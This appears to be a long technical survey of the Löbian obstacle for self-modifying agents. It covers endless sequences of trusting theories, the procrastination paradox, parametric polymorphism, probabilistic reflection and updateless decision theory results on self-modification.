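This exception has a limit, because an agent that built both parents and can infer the child's code and truthfulness from theirs outranks the child. The exception is also hard to use for an agent that acts only on proofs. Such an agent starts its approval proof by reading the successor's code, and here part of that code is hidden. It would need some other proof that the hidden part never leads the child to a false conclusion.

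### Dropping the first theory

Pakhomov and Walsh reach a similar limit by a different proof, which uses Gödel's second theorem and does not mention ordinals. The proof concerns theories that are Π3-sound, meaning that all their Π3 theorems are true. An example of a Π3 statement is "for every greenhouse, there is a day after which no plant in it ever freezes".

No program can write out an endless sequence of theories in which the first is Π3-sound and each proves that the next is Π3-sound.

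Every theory in the sequence must contain a weak form of arithmetic. The proof relies on the fact that a theory is Π3-sound exactly when it is consistent with every true Π2 statement. Let D be the sentence "some program does write out such a sequence", and add D to weak arithmetic as an axiom. In this enlarged theory one can argue as follows:

1. By D, there is a sequence U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on. Drop U₀. A slightly altered program writes out the rest.
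2. In the shortened sequence, each theory still proves the next one Π3-sound. This is a true Π2 statement, since it says that for every theory on the list there is a certain proof. U₀ is Π3-sound, so adding the statement to U₀ creates no contradiction.
3. U₀ also proves that U₁ is Π3-sound. With the added statement, it therefore proves that the shortened sequence meets all the conditions, and so it proves D.
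4. A consistent theory that contains weak arithmetic thus proves D, which means that weak arithmetic and D are consistent together.

Weak arithmetic with D proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Weak arithmetic therefore refutes D, and D is false.

The theorem rules out endless lines but doesn't limit the length of a finite one. Whether it applies depends on how much the parent trusts its successor to get right. Endless sequences that a program can list exist if each theory proves only that the next is consistent, or only that the next theory's Π2 theorems are true. A parent whose goal has the form of the greenhouse example needs more than that. The theorem also covers Fallenstein and Soares's agents, which use the whole soundness schema.

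### Nonstandard numbers and the button that nobody presses

An endless line is possible even with full soundness schemas if the first theory does not have to be sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed one in 2013. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013) that the theories in their line are consistent but unsound. According to a result of Stuart Armstrong and Fallenstein, which Yudkowsky reported in a 2013 note on the procrastination paradox, the same is true of all such lines. The theories in such a line have only nonstandard models.

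A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model of PA, but PA has other models. To see why, suppose we add a new name, c, to the language of PA, with the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1" and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number satisfies those few, so no proof reaches a contradiction. The new theory is therefore consistent, and every consistent theory has a model. In a model of this one, c is larger than every ordinary number, and such numbers are called nonstandard. Subtracting 1 from c repeatedly never reaches an ordinary number.

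A theory with only nonstandard models cannot be sound, because the ordinary numbers would be a model if all its theorems were true of them. When a program can list the sequence, Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem gives the same conclusion and also shows that at least one of the false theorems is a Π3 statement. Armstrong and Fallenstein's proof also covers some sequences that no program can list, but only those that a formula of arithmetic can define.

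An example by Albert Visser from 1988 makes the role of nonstandard numbers easier to see. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, give a version of it:

If no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the axioms of Uₙ are the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁. Otherwise, Uₙ is a weak arithmetic.

If ZF were inconsistent, and N were the smallest number encoding a contradiction, U_N would be the weak arithmetic and U₀ would be N levels above it, at the top of an ordinary finite stack. But ZF is presumably consistent, so the line never reaches a base. By a variant of the argument that drops the first theory, every theory in the line then proves that ZF is inconsistent. In each of their models, some number N encodes the contradiction, and N must be nonstandard. U₀ therefore proves that it is at the top of a finite stack, but in its models the height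 of that stack is larger than every ordinary natural number.

The procrastination paradox, in which an agent always puts off pressing a button, shows how this can lead to a failure to act. Suppose agent n reasons in Uₙ and is in charge at step n. Suppose also that each agent has enough time to find the proof it needs and can tell that its successor's search will finish. Because Uₙ proves that whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true, agent n can leave pressing the button to agent n+1.

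Every agent reasons this way, so nobody presses the button. "Someone eventually presses the button" is therefore false, even though it is a theorem of every Uₙ. It is true in the nonstandard models, where an agent with a nonstandard number presses the button.

A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compared the argument to a recursion with no base case. Each agent shows that the button gets pressed if a later agent's reasoning is right, but no agent presses it. The commenter added that the button gets pressed if the line of agents has to end, either because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in an ordering with no endless descent.

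Fallenstein and Soares observe that this reasoning depends only on enough trust in the successor, not on the details of formal proof. An agent that works in ZFC lacks that trust, so it presses the button itself. They therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Sequences that no program can list

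Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem covers only sequences that a program can write out. The logicians Montalbán and Shavrukov each asked what happens if the program has help, such as an oracle that correctly reports whether any given program will stop. In December 2025 Łełyk and Walsh showed that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence and on what each theory proves about the next.

The formula may define each theory's axioms directly, or it may specify a program that lists them. If it specifies programs, each theory may prove that whichever program fits the description of the next one lists the axioms of a Π3-sound theory, or it may prove this about the actual next program without using the description. The table sorts the results for Π3-soundness by how "there is" and "for all" alternate at the front of the formula. Formulas that begin with a single "there is" describe exactly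 the sequences that a program can list.

| What the formula picks out | What each theory trusts | Forms that allow no endless sequence | A form that allows one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms | The theory with those axioms | there is | for all |
| Programs | Whichever program fits the description | there is, for all | for all, there is |
| Programs | The actual program | there is, for all | none given |

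In the last row, the negative result also requires each theory to prove that some program fits the description of the next one.

Agents could hardly use the opening that the first row seems to leave just beyond what a program can list. A parent has to give its successor a program, and with a "for all" formula no amount of checking would confirm that a sentence is an axiom. The rows about programs are closer to an agent's situation. A program with the halting oracle can write out only sequences whose descriptions can take the form "there is, for all", so these results show that the halting oracle would not be enough either. A stronger oracle, which can also determine whether programs that consult the first oracle will stop, would be enough to write out the endless sequence in the second row.

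Endless lines of full trust also exist among true theories of arithmetic. Alexander studies families of theories placed along an ordering that a program can list, where each theory knows the codes of those below it and trusts them. If the ordering has no endless descent, all the theories in the family can be true. If this never worked for orderings with an endless descent, one could tell the two kinds of ordering apart by checking whether the theories were true. But knowing every truth of arithmetic is not enough to tell them apart, so some family of true theories must contain an endless line.

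By Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem, no program can write out that line in order, although a program can list the whole family. An agent in the family that starts on such a line always has a successor from which the line could continue forever. It also has successors from which every line ends, and no program can always pick one from which the line could continue forever.

This possibility disappears if the theories can express enough about sets of numbers. Pakhomov and Walsh consider extensions of ACA₀, a theory with variables for such sets, and the stronger soundness principle for statements that begin "for every set of numbers". They prove that if the first theory is sound in this sense, there is no endless sequence in which each theory proves the next one sound, whether or not a program can list the sequence. The proof again drops the first theory, but this time it adds the true statement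 "there is a set of numbers that encodes the shortened sequence". A theory that is sound in the stronger sense is consistent with every true statement of that form.

Whether a program is an ordinal notation is also a question about all sets of numbers, which is why Alexander's theorem on ranks does not need a listable line either. When Alexander adds a predicate for computable ordinals to the families of theories, with a few basic facts about it, the theories in a family with an endless descent can no longer all be true. The same limit applies to agents whose theories extend ZFC, because their soundness schemas cover formulas about sets of numbers. These agents cannot form an endless line, even an unlistable one.

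### What outside input would change

A line of agents that receives no input is always listable, because a program can simulate each agent in turn until it builds its successor, and write out each agent's theory along the way.

Sensors and coin flips can make a line unpredictable, but they cannot guarantee that it goes on forever. Suppose each agent proves its successor's theory Π3-sound, and the line continues however the coins land. Then it continues even if every coin lands heads. A program can list that all-heads line, so Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem rules it out. A line might still happen to go on forever, but only if its inputs followed a pattern that no program could produce.

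An agent can also learn new mathematics from its inputs. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent learns from a trusted professor that ε₀ is an ordinal. A child that learns this after its creation might then outrank its parent. Alexander replies that the child has made only finitely many observations at any given time, and that if someone told the parent about them, the parent would rank higher again.

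That answers the objection for one parent and one child. Over an endless line of agents, the professor could supply infinitely many new facts, and no finite message to the first agent would contain them all. But the agents would be relying on a source whose reliability none of them had proved, as they would with new axioms from an agent's designers.

Alexander's reply also limits what two parents can achieve by keeping secrets. Suppose a population descends from finitely many programs and receives nothing from outside, not even random numbers. Now add the code of those first programs to what every agent knows, without changing which children they build. The added facts are true, so truthful agents remain truthful, and parents still know that their children are truthful. But each parent can now work out its child's whole code, including the part the other parent had hidden, so the parent outranks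 the child. Every line in the population must therefore end, even if secrecy lets some children outrank their parents along the way.

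## The case that a line of trust can go on for ever

Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem rules out an endless line of trust only if the first theory is Π3-sound, meaning that every Π3 statement it proves is true, and each theory proves that the next one is Π3-sound. A designer who gives up either condition can have an endless line. Logicians and alignment researchers have found several, most of them repaired versions of simpler ideas that fail.

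### A line in which every theory trusts the next

Number the theories from the top, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, and let each one trust the next:

> Uₙ = PA + the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁

MIRI's researchers call this a waterfall. An agent in U₀ could approve a successor in U₁ by the usual five-line proof, that successor could approve one in U₂, and no theory would be the last.

It isn't obvious that the formula defines anything, since it explains each theory by another one further down and never reaches a base. Will Sawin and Fallenstein settled the question at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Stiennon (2013) explains in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* that a self-referring construction like Gödel's produces a sequence that fits the definition. Any two such sequences have the same theorems at every place, and PA can prove this.

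The second fact is fatal to the line:

1. Drop U₀ and renumber the rest, so that U₁ comes first. The shifted sequence fits the same definition, because the definition treats every n alike.
2. The shifted sequence therefore has the same theorems as the original at every place. In particular, U₁ has the same theorems as U₀, and PA proves this.
3. U₀ proves that U₁ is sound. It therefore proves that U₀ is sound, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

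The same argument applies at every other place. Stiennon gives an even shorter version. A sequence of inconsistent theories also fits the definition, so it is the only sequence that does.

Weakening the trust to mere consistency does not save the line. Let F be the sentence "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves F. Each Uₙ contains PA, so it proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
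2. But Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. Each Uₙ is therefore inconsistent, which is what F states.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves F, then F". By Löb's theorem PA proves F, and since PA is sound, F is true.

This argument needs PA to prove, in one statement, that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay each found that this requirement is essential, answering a question of Haim Gaifman's. As Łełyk and Walsh state the theorem, a program can list an endless sequence of sound theories, all containing PA, in which each proves the next consistent. But PA cannot prove, for any listable sequence of consistent theories, that this pattern holds all the way down. An endless line of trust therefore has to be built so that each agent can prove its successor's theory consistent, although PA cannot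 prove that this holds for every agent in the line.

### Trust that depends on a check

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to do this, which he and Yudkowsky published in their 2013 paper. The axioms of Uₙ are those of PA and, for each formula φ(x), this one:

> If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every number x, if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

An agent in U₅₀₀ decodes the number 500, finds that it is not a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and can then use the soundness schema for U₅₀₁. The rest of the approval proof stays the same. PA can do this check for any particular number, but it cannot prove that every number passes, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent.

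Jacob Hilton supplied a proof that the theories are consistent, provided that ZF is:

1. Reason in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let m be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. The condition fails at m, so the extra axioms of U_m have no effect and U_m proves the same theorems as PA. One place up, U_(m−1) is PA+1, and at the top U₀ is PA+m. ZF proves that PA+m is consistent.
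2. ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then U₀ is consistent". Turned around, this is "if U₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
3. Now suppose that U₀ really is inconsistent. ZF can check the contradiction, so by step 2 it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

So if ZF is consistent, U₀ is too. Every later theory is then also consistent, because each one's consistency is a Π1 theorem of the theory before it.

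The drawback is that all these theories prove that ZF is inconsistent. This follows from the inconsistency of the naive line. Let Vₙ be Uₙ with the extra axiom "ZF is consistent".

1. The new axiom settles the condition for every n at once. PA can therefore see that each Vₙ proves the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁.
2. If Uₙ₊₁ proved that ZF is inconsistent, then by the schema ZF would be inconsistent, which the new axiom denies. Vₙ therefore proves that Uₙ₊₁ does not refute the new axiom, which means that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent.
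3. PA can see that step 2 holds for every n, so the argument from Löb's theorem applies and every Vₙ is inconsistent. Uₙ therefore refutes the axiom that was added to it.

Replacing ZF with another consistent theory only changes what the agents are wrong about. The three steps work for any condition that holds for every number, if PA can confirm each case individually but cannot prove that the condition holds for all numbers. Whichever such condition is used, the theories will prove that it fails for some number.

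An agent in this line could therefore start an endless search for a contradiction in ZF and expect it to find one. An agent whose goal is that something never happens is safer, because consistency is enough for that kind of goal.

### Visser's hierarchy and the same trick with truth

Visser's line, built 25 years earlier, differs only in its condition, which covers every number up to n, while Herreshoff's covers only n. The difference would matter only if ZF were inconsistent. Infinitely many numbers would then encode contradictions, and Herreshoff's line would break up into an endless series of finite stacks, while Visser's would contain just one.

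*A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (Visser, 1988) contrasts descending hierarchies with the ascending stacks that Feferman studied. In an ascending stack, mathematicians reach each new theory by reflecting on one they already accept. Descending hierarchies "rest on presumption", because each theory includes the claim that the next one is sound, and there is no bottom theory to support these claims. Visser calls such theories "thoroughly ungrounded". He wrote the paper as a case study of that condition and did not intend his hierarchy as a remedy for anything.

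*Waterfall Truth Predicates*, an online post, also applies the trick to truth predicates. By Tarski's theorem a language cannot define its own truth, but one can add a predicate for truth in the original language, then another for truth in the enlarged language, and so on. The post reverses the order, so that each predicate covers sentences that contain only later predicates. The result runs into a paradox found by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which each sentence of an endless list states that all the later ones are false. Suppose the tenth sentence is true. Then the eleventh is false, and so are all those after it. But the eleventh states that all those after it are false, so it is also true, which is a contradiction. The tenth sentence is therefore false, and the same argument applies to every other sentence. But then each sentence is also true, because all the later ones are false.

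The post avoids an outright contradiction by giving each predicate Herreshoff's condition. The theory can then prove each sentence on the list false, but it can't conclude that they are all false. We can draw that conclusion from outside the theory, and it makes the sentences true, so the theory has proved falsehoods. A reply to the post argues that Hilton's proof still shows the theory to be consistent, and recommends a condition like Visser's. Here too the repair makes the theory consistent but not sound.

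### Passing on only consistency

At the December 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found an endless line in which every theory is sound. It keeps Herreshoff's condition, with ZFC in place of ZF, but each theory vouches only for the consistency of the next:

> Uₙ = PA + "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent"

Hilton's argument works almost unchanged. If ZFC were inconsistent and m were the smallest number encoding a contradiction, U₀ would be PA with m consistency levels, which ZFC can prove consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, every Uₙ is too. Each Uₙ is then also sound, because the only axiom it adds to PA is that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent if the condition holds, and Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

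The argument that showed Herreshoff's theories refute ZF fails at its second step for the theories Uₙ. Uₙ proves only that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, which does not rule out Uₙ₊₁ wrongly proving that ZFC is inconsistent. In fact, Uₙ₊₁ does not prove this.

Fallenstein remarks that the construction also works without set theory, if the condition is instead that n does not encode a contradiction in U₀. Under this condition, if U₀ were inconsistent, it would be PA with some finite number of consistency levels. Anyone who believes that all those finite stacks are consistent can therefore accept the endless line. The same reasoning works with ZFC at the base in place of PA, so an agent in such a line need not give up any ordinary mathematics.

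Consistency is enough for a parent to trust the successor's Π1 theorems, so the approval proof works whenever "act b is safe" is a Π1 statement. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". It qualifies if a calculation of limited length can determine whether the world has been destroyed before a given time t. This is possible, for example, if the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen in it before t.

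The successors still become weaker in one respect, since Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent and Uₙ₊₁ cannot prove this itself. But each theory proves everything the next one proves, so their proof-theoretic ordinals never rise along the line, and because ordinals cannot fall forever, they must eventually stay the same. Fallenstein conjectured that they all equal PA's ordinal, ε₀, but had not had time to check. Kreisel showed that adding true arithmetical sentences leaves the ordinal unchanged. Each theory is PA plus one true Π1 sentence, so his result implies that the conjecture is correct. The argument that Freund recalls shows that the theories do not lose any provably total functions either.

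This line also answers part of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's telomere objection. Agents in every generation can prove that PA is consistent, so they can trust any Π1 statement that an assistant proves in PA. They cannot trust the assistant's report that a program will eventually stop unless they see the proof.

### One theory with an unspecified number

Fallenstein had earlier proposed a different solution, in which every generation uses the same theory. The proof in the original post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, was flawed, and Fallenstein replaced it with a corrected version. The method is called parametric polymorphism, after the programming term for code that works the same way on data of any type.

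The language of PA gets one new name, κ, which stands for some natural number. No axiom gives its value. The theory, P, has the axioms of PA and, for each formula C, this one:

> For every number x, if P proves C(x) and κ is greater than 0, then C(x) holds with κ−1 in place of κ.

If the axiom kept κ unchanged, P would prove its own soundness schema whenever κ was greater than 0. Instead, the axiom replaces κ with a smaller number, so when P proves that a statement about κ is provable in P, the axiom lets it conclude only that the statement holds for the smaller number.

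P is sound in the sense that its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so all the axioms are true and the theorems are too. If the theorems are true when κ is 6, they are also true when κ is 7, because the new axioms then state that P's theorems hold for 6, which is correct, and true axioms give true theorems. The same argument applies to each number and the next.

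An agent that uses P also needs a new rule of action. It does an act only if P proves that the act will keep things safe for the next κ steps. Suppose that the greenhouse program, whose goal is now that no pipe ever bursts, is considering a successor that will follow this rule, with the same theory, from the next step on. The proof has three parts:

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps to keep safe.
2. If κ is greater than 0, consider any act of the successor's first step. The successor does it only if P proves that it keeps the pipes safe for κ steps. By the new axiom, it really does keep them safe for κ−1 steps.
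3. The parent checks the present step directly. One step plus κ−1 steps makes κ steps.

P therefore proves that building the successor keeps the pipes safe for κ steps, and the successor can use the same proof to approve the next one without using up a level. From outside, we can see that the proof holds however large κ is, whether a thousand or 10^100, so no pipe will burst at any step. P itself cannot combine these cases into the single statement that no pipe ever bursts.

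In the game from Fallenstein's first post, a player that uses P accepts a copy of itself every time, which AI(7) could not do. (If the host offers nothing but copies, the score doubles forever and nobody collects it, because the rule asks only that nothing be lost.)

P proves less mathematics than this suggests. Any theorem of P that does not mention κ must follow even when κ is 0. The new axioms have no effect in that case, so PA already proves the theorem. Apart from statements about κ, the agent can therefore prove only the theorems of PA at every generation, and it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem even in the first. A designer who wants stronger mathematics has to put it into the base theory. Mathematical strength may also decline if κ is handled differently. One of the workshop notes in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) is Fallenstein's "Decreasing mathematical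 strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism".

Fallenstein and Soares presented a further development of the idea, called model polymorphism, at a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence. Documents published by the funder Open Philanthropy link model polymorphism to a later paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, which mainly contributed to work on a theorem prover.

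### Stacks of unknown height

Herreshoff's line and Fallenstein's κ can both look like an ordinary finite stack in disguise, with a height that the agent is unable to find out. For parametric polymorphism this is almost exactly right. If we add the axiom "κ = 7" to P, the resulting theory proves the same sentences of ordinary arithmetic as PA+7:

- With κ equal to 0, P gives only PA.
- With κ equal to 1, it can use whatever it proves for the case κ = 0, which amounts to the soundness schema for PA.
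- Each further unit adds one more level in the same way.

A proof in P therefore works in finite stacks of every height. The agent never relies on how many levels it has, so it doesn't run out of them. Its only belief about the height is that κ is some number, and this belief is true.

Herreshoff's line fits the description less well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remark that if the condition failed beyond some number m, the construction would give back PA with m levels. Like the first theory in Visser's line, U₀ proves that it is a finite stack of this sort. It cannot name the height, because it can check of each particular number that the condition holds there. An agent in this line is therefore sure that its stack is finite, can confirm that the height exceeds any particular number, and passes the same belief on to each successor. If ZF is consistent, the belief is false, because the condition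 never fails and no such height exists.

The line that passes on only consistency really has no end, and is not a finite stack in disguise. Its theories would also shrink to a finite stack if ZFC were inconsistent, but none of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent, and the agents' beliefs are all true.

In practice, a designer gains less from either disguised stack than "endless" suggests. An ordinary stack of 10^100 levels on PA would also outlast any agent. It contains no falsehoods, and until the last level it proves more mathematics than P. Parametric polymorphism does answer the objection of principle, because successors are not weaker than their parents. But it does not give the agent trust in its own theory either, since P proves its own consistency only on the assumption that κ is greater than 0, which it cannot prove.

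### Statements about what eventually happens

Between consistency and the Π3-soundness that no endless line can pass on lies the case of Π2 statements, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Pakhomov and Walsh found an endless line for this case. Each theory consists of a weak arithmetic and one sentence, φₙ, which makes two claims about some number p:

- p encodes a proof, in a fragment of PA called IΣ2, of a false statement that some search succeeds.
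- The weak arithmetic with p−n levels of Π2-soundness on top of it is itself Π2-sound.

The weak arithmetic can verify, for any particular number, that it does not encode such a proof. So p must be greater than n, which leaves at least one level. Removing one leaves p−(n+1) levels, the number in φₙ₊₁, so φₙ implies that the next theory is Π2-sound.

This is another stack whose height does not exist, and Pakhomov and Walsh openly describe it as a descent from a nonstandard number. IΣ2 is sound, so p does not exist and every φₙ is false. Yet adding these false statements to IΣ2 does not make it prove any false Π2 statement. By a version of Gödel's second theorem, a Π2-sound theory stays Π2-sound when we add the false claim that it is not, and every φₙ follows from IΣ2 together with that claim about IΣ2.

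The theories do not have to contain a falsehood, however. Raising Christiano and Fallenstein's construction by one class gives a line for Π2 statements in which every theory is sound:

> Uₙ = PA + "if n does not encode a ZFC proof of a false statement that some search succeeds, then Uₙ₊₁ is Π2-sound"

This needs a slightly stronger assumption, that ZFC is itself Π2-sound. PA can then confirm the condition at each n, because whenever n encodes a proof that a search succeeds, the search does succeed and PA can follow it to the end. The rest is Hilton's argument again:

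1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that the condition fails somewhere, first at m. The extra axiom of U_m is then true, because its condition is false. So U_m is sound, the axiom of the theory before it is true, and so on up to U₀. ZFC therefore proves that if U₀ is not Π2-sound, ZFC is.
2. Suppose U₀ proved that some search succeeds when it does not. Add to ZFC the true statement that this search fails. The enlarged theory can see U₀'s mistake, so by step 1 it proves that ZFC is Π2-sound.
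3. If ZFC is Π2-sound, it cannot have proved that the search succeeds, because the search fails. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency and is inconsistent. But then ZFC proves that the search succeeds, which contradicts the assumption about ZFC.

U₀ is therefore Π2-sound, so its Π2 theorem that U₁ is Π2-sound is true. The same reasoning applies to each later theory in turn. All the added axioms are true, so every theory is sound.

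The drawback of this line is time. An agent only has to decode a number to confirm Herreshoff's condition. With this line, if the number encodes a proof that some search succeeds, the agent may have to run the search, which can take longer than any agent has.

The delay prevents the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent presses the button unless it finds, within its time limit, a proof that it can leave the job to its successor. If every agent found such a proof, nobody would press the button, although the theories would have proved that somebody does. A Π2-sound theory cannot prove that falsehood, so at least one agent must fail to find a proof in time and press the button itself.

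### Which goals allow an endless line

Whether a line has to end depends on the form of the statements that a parent must trust its successor to get right.

| What each agent trusts its successor to prove correctly | Can a program list an endless line of sound theories? | Result | A goal of this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π1 statements | Yes | Christiano and Fallenstein's line | The world is never destroyed. |
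| Π2 statements | Yes | The same construction, one class higher | Every request eventually gets an answer. |
| Π3 statements | No | Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem | In every greenhouse, there is a day after which no plant ever freezes. |
| All arithmetical statements | No | The same theorem; Herreshoff's and Visser's lines are consistent but unsound | Any goal that arithmetic can express |

A designer can often move a goal up the table by adding a deadline. "Every request gets an answer within an hour" is a Π1 statement, because a single late answer would refute it and anyone could confirm that it was late. The greenhouse goal becomes Π1 too if the frosts have to stop by the end of the first year. Most of what people want from a machine has a deadline, even if nobody states it.

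Agents that compare expected utilities can be on either side. Fallenstein and Soares's agents have to prove that an action is at least as good as the fallback. If a program can calculate both values to any precision, this is a Π1 statement, since a precise enough calculation would reveal any shortfall. This may well be true for an agent that discounts the future at a fixed rate, which could then use the sound consistency line even though Fallenstein and Soares gave it the whole soundness schema. An agent that cares about its average score over an unlimited future has to prove statements like "The long-run average will not fall below 10." This means that for every margin, however small, there is a time after which the average never drops below 10 by more than that margin. That is a Π3 statement, and a line of sound theories that passes on trust in such statements has to end.

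## Trust that does not rest on proof

In every line of successors discussed so far, finite or endless, a parent needs a proof to approve its successor. Some researchers conclude that the limit on levels comes from this requirement and not from self-modification itself. An agent that accepts something less than proof may have no levels to use up.

### Relying on a belief that the agent cannot prove

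The simplest proposal starts from the fact that an agent acting on a proof in its theory T already relies on T being sound, although it cannot prove this. Logic alone could not establish soundness, because whether T's theorems are true depends on what its symbols refer to. A chess program whose rules leave out castling may reason perfectly and still be wrong about what its opponent can do. The agent therefore needs an unproved belief that connects T to the world. According to the proposal, it can then apply this belief to any proof in T, whoever finds the proof. It can leave the search to a successor with more computing power, and the successor can do the same. The belief replaces the soundness schema, and the reasoning does not depend on the number of generations.

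Demski objected to this argument in an online exchange. If the agent uses the belief in its reasoning, he argued, the belief is in effect a new axiom and the agent works in T+1, so it still cannot trust agents that share the belief. If it does not use the belief, its decisions do not change and it still cannot approve the successor. The proposal's defender answered that the agent only has to trust the successor's proofs in T, not its beliefs about T, and that a definition of trust under which no agent can trust itself is a bad one. Demski later said he had been wrong to insist on a definition that produces the obstacle, though he still had not understood the alternative.

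The belief makes a difference only if it changes the rule of action. For example, designers could let the agent take an action if T proves it safe, or if the action only builds a successor that follows the same rule. No theory has to prove its own soundness, and the line of successors can go on forever. If T is sound, no agent in the line does direct harm, because T proves every action safe except building a successor. But the designers have decided for the agent which successors to trust. The rule also permits the procrastination paradox, since each agent can leave a task to the next.

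### From proof to high probability

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong was considering a scheme that Christiano and others proposed in 2013. In this scheme, a reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, but it knows those probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin of error.

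The margin prevents a contradiction over sentences such as "I give this sentence a probability below 30 per cent". A reasoner that knew it gave the sentence exactly 29 per cent could see that it was true, and one that knew it gave exactly 30 per cent could see that it was false. With a margin, the reasoner can give the sentence almost exactly 30 per cent and remain unsure whether the probability is below 30.

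The margin also blocks the usual proof of Löb's theorem. One step of that proof goes from "T proves φ" to "T proves that T proves φ". A reasoner that is at least 99 per cent sure of φ can be almost certain only that it is at least, say, 98.9 per cent sure, but the proof requires the original 99 per cent.

Löb's theorem itself fails too. The reasoner knows that 0 = 1 is false and that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 1 per cent. It can prove "if I am 99 per cent sure that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" because the condition is false. If the theorem applied, the reasoner would have to prove 0 = 1, and it does not.

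Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not show that such an agent would trust its successors. *Vingean reflection*, which summarizes a MIRI workshop, reports that nobody there knew whether Christiano's scheme overcomes the Löbian obstacle.

Researchers who work on proof-based systems reply that the scheme has the opposite fault. Fallenstein and Soares report that it allows endless postponement in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. Fallenstein had worked this out in a brief technical report, "Procrastination in probabilistic logic", which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions.

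*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows how postponement arises in a simpler model derived from the scheme. Agents consult an oracle that gives probabilities for their own and one another's choices. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. Otherwise it may either press the button or not.

1. Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses the button is below 1. Then the probability that agent 6 or a later agent presses it is also below 1.
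2. Agent 5 must therefore press the button, so the probability in step 1 is 1 after all.
3. The same argument applies to every agent. Each one is told by the oracle that somebody later will certainly press the button, so each one may leave it alone.

The oracle's answers remain consistent even if nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein suggested considering only goals that sufficiently late actions barely affect, as when an agent discounts the future. Delaying the press then leads to a worse outcome by the agent's goal, so the agent has a reason to press the button now.

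### Agents that maximize expected utility

Demski and colleagues define trust without mentioning proof, replacing the soundness schema with a comparison of expected utilities. An agent trusts its later self if, given the chance to change what its later self will do, it does not prefer to.

Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete plan, with a response to every possible observation. If success depends only on outward behaviour, an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a plan that involves self-modification, because a plan with the same behaviour and no self-modification is equally good. But this agent settles all its later choices in advance, so there are no later decisions it would need to trust.

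UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time and leaves the later choices open. The main result about it needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modifying action is worth the same as an outwardly identical action without the modification, given that the agent makes the fixed response anyway. |
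| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will take the action with the highest expected utility, though it need not know which action that is. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action which looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination of a present and a later action. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whichever later action belongs to the best combination" as from the best combination it can name. |

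Under these assumptions, Demski and colleagues prove the following:

> UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

Suppose the greenhouse program could rewrite its code tonight to set how it will respond to a cold morning tomorrow. Fairness implies that the rewrite is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action tonight and a response tomorrow. Faith in joint argmax means that the program expects to do at least as well if tomorrow's response is whichever one belongs to the best combination. The coordination and knowledge assumptions imply that it will choose that response anyway, so it loses nothing by waiting until morning to decide.

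The argument uses no levels and works equally well every night. It covers the case where Fallenstein and Soares's agents can use up a level without changing their code.

Whether coordination succeeds depends heavily on the assumptions, however. Demski and colleagues give an example in which it fails. An agent presses a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first choice is erased before the second, though it always knows which turn it is. It wins $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it is 90 per cent sure that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green only $1. An agent that chooses one action at a time would therefore press red twice, but it would rewrite itself to press green twice if it could.

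Demski and colleagues consider faith in joint argmax a strong assumption too. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. All five assumptions concern the agent's expectations, which could be wrong. The assumptions also exclude rewrites whose only benefit is faster thinking, since only outward behaviour counts. Under the theorem, an agent has reason not to modify itself, but no criterion for when to approve a more capable successor.

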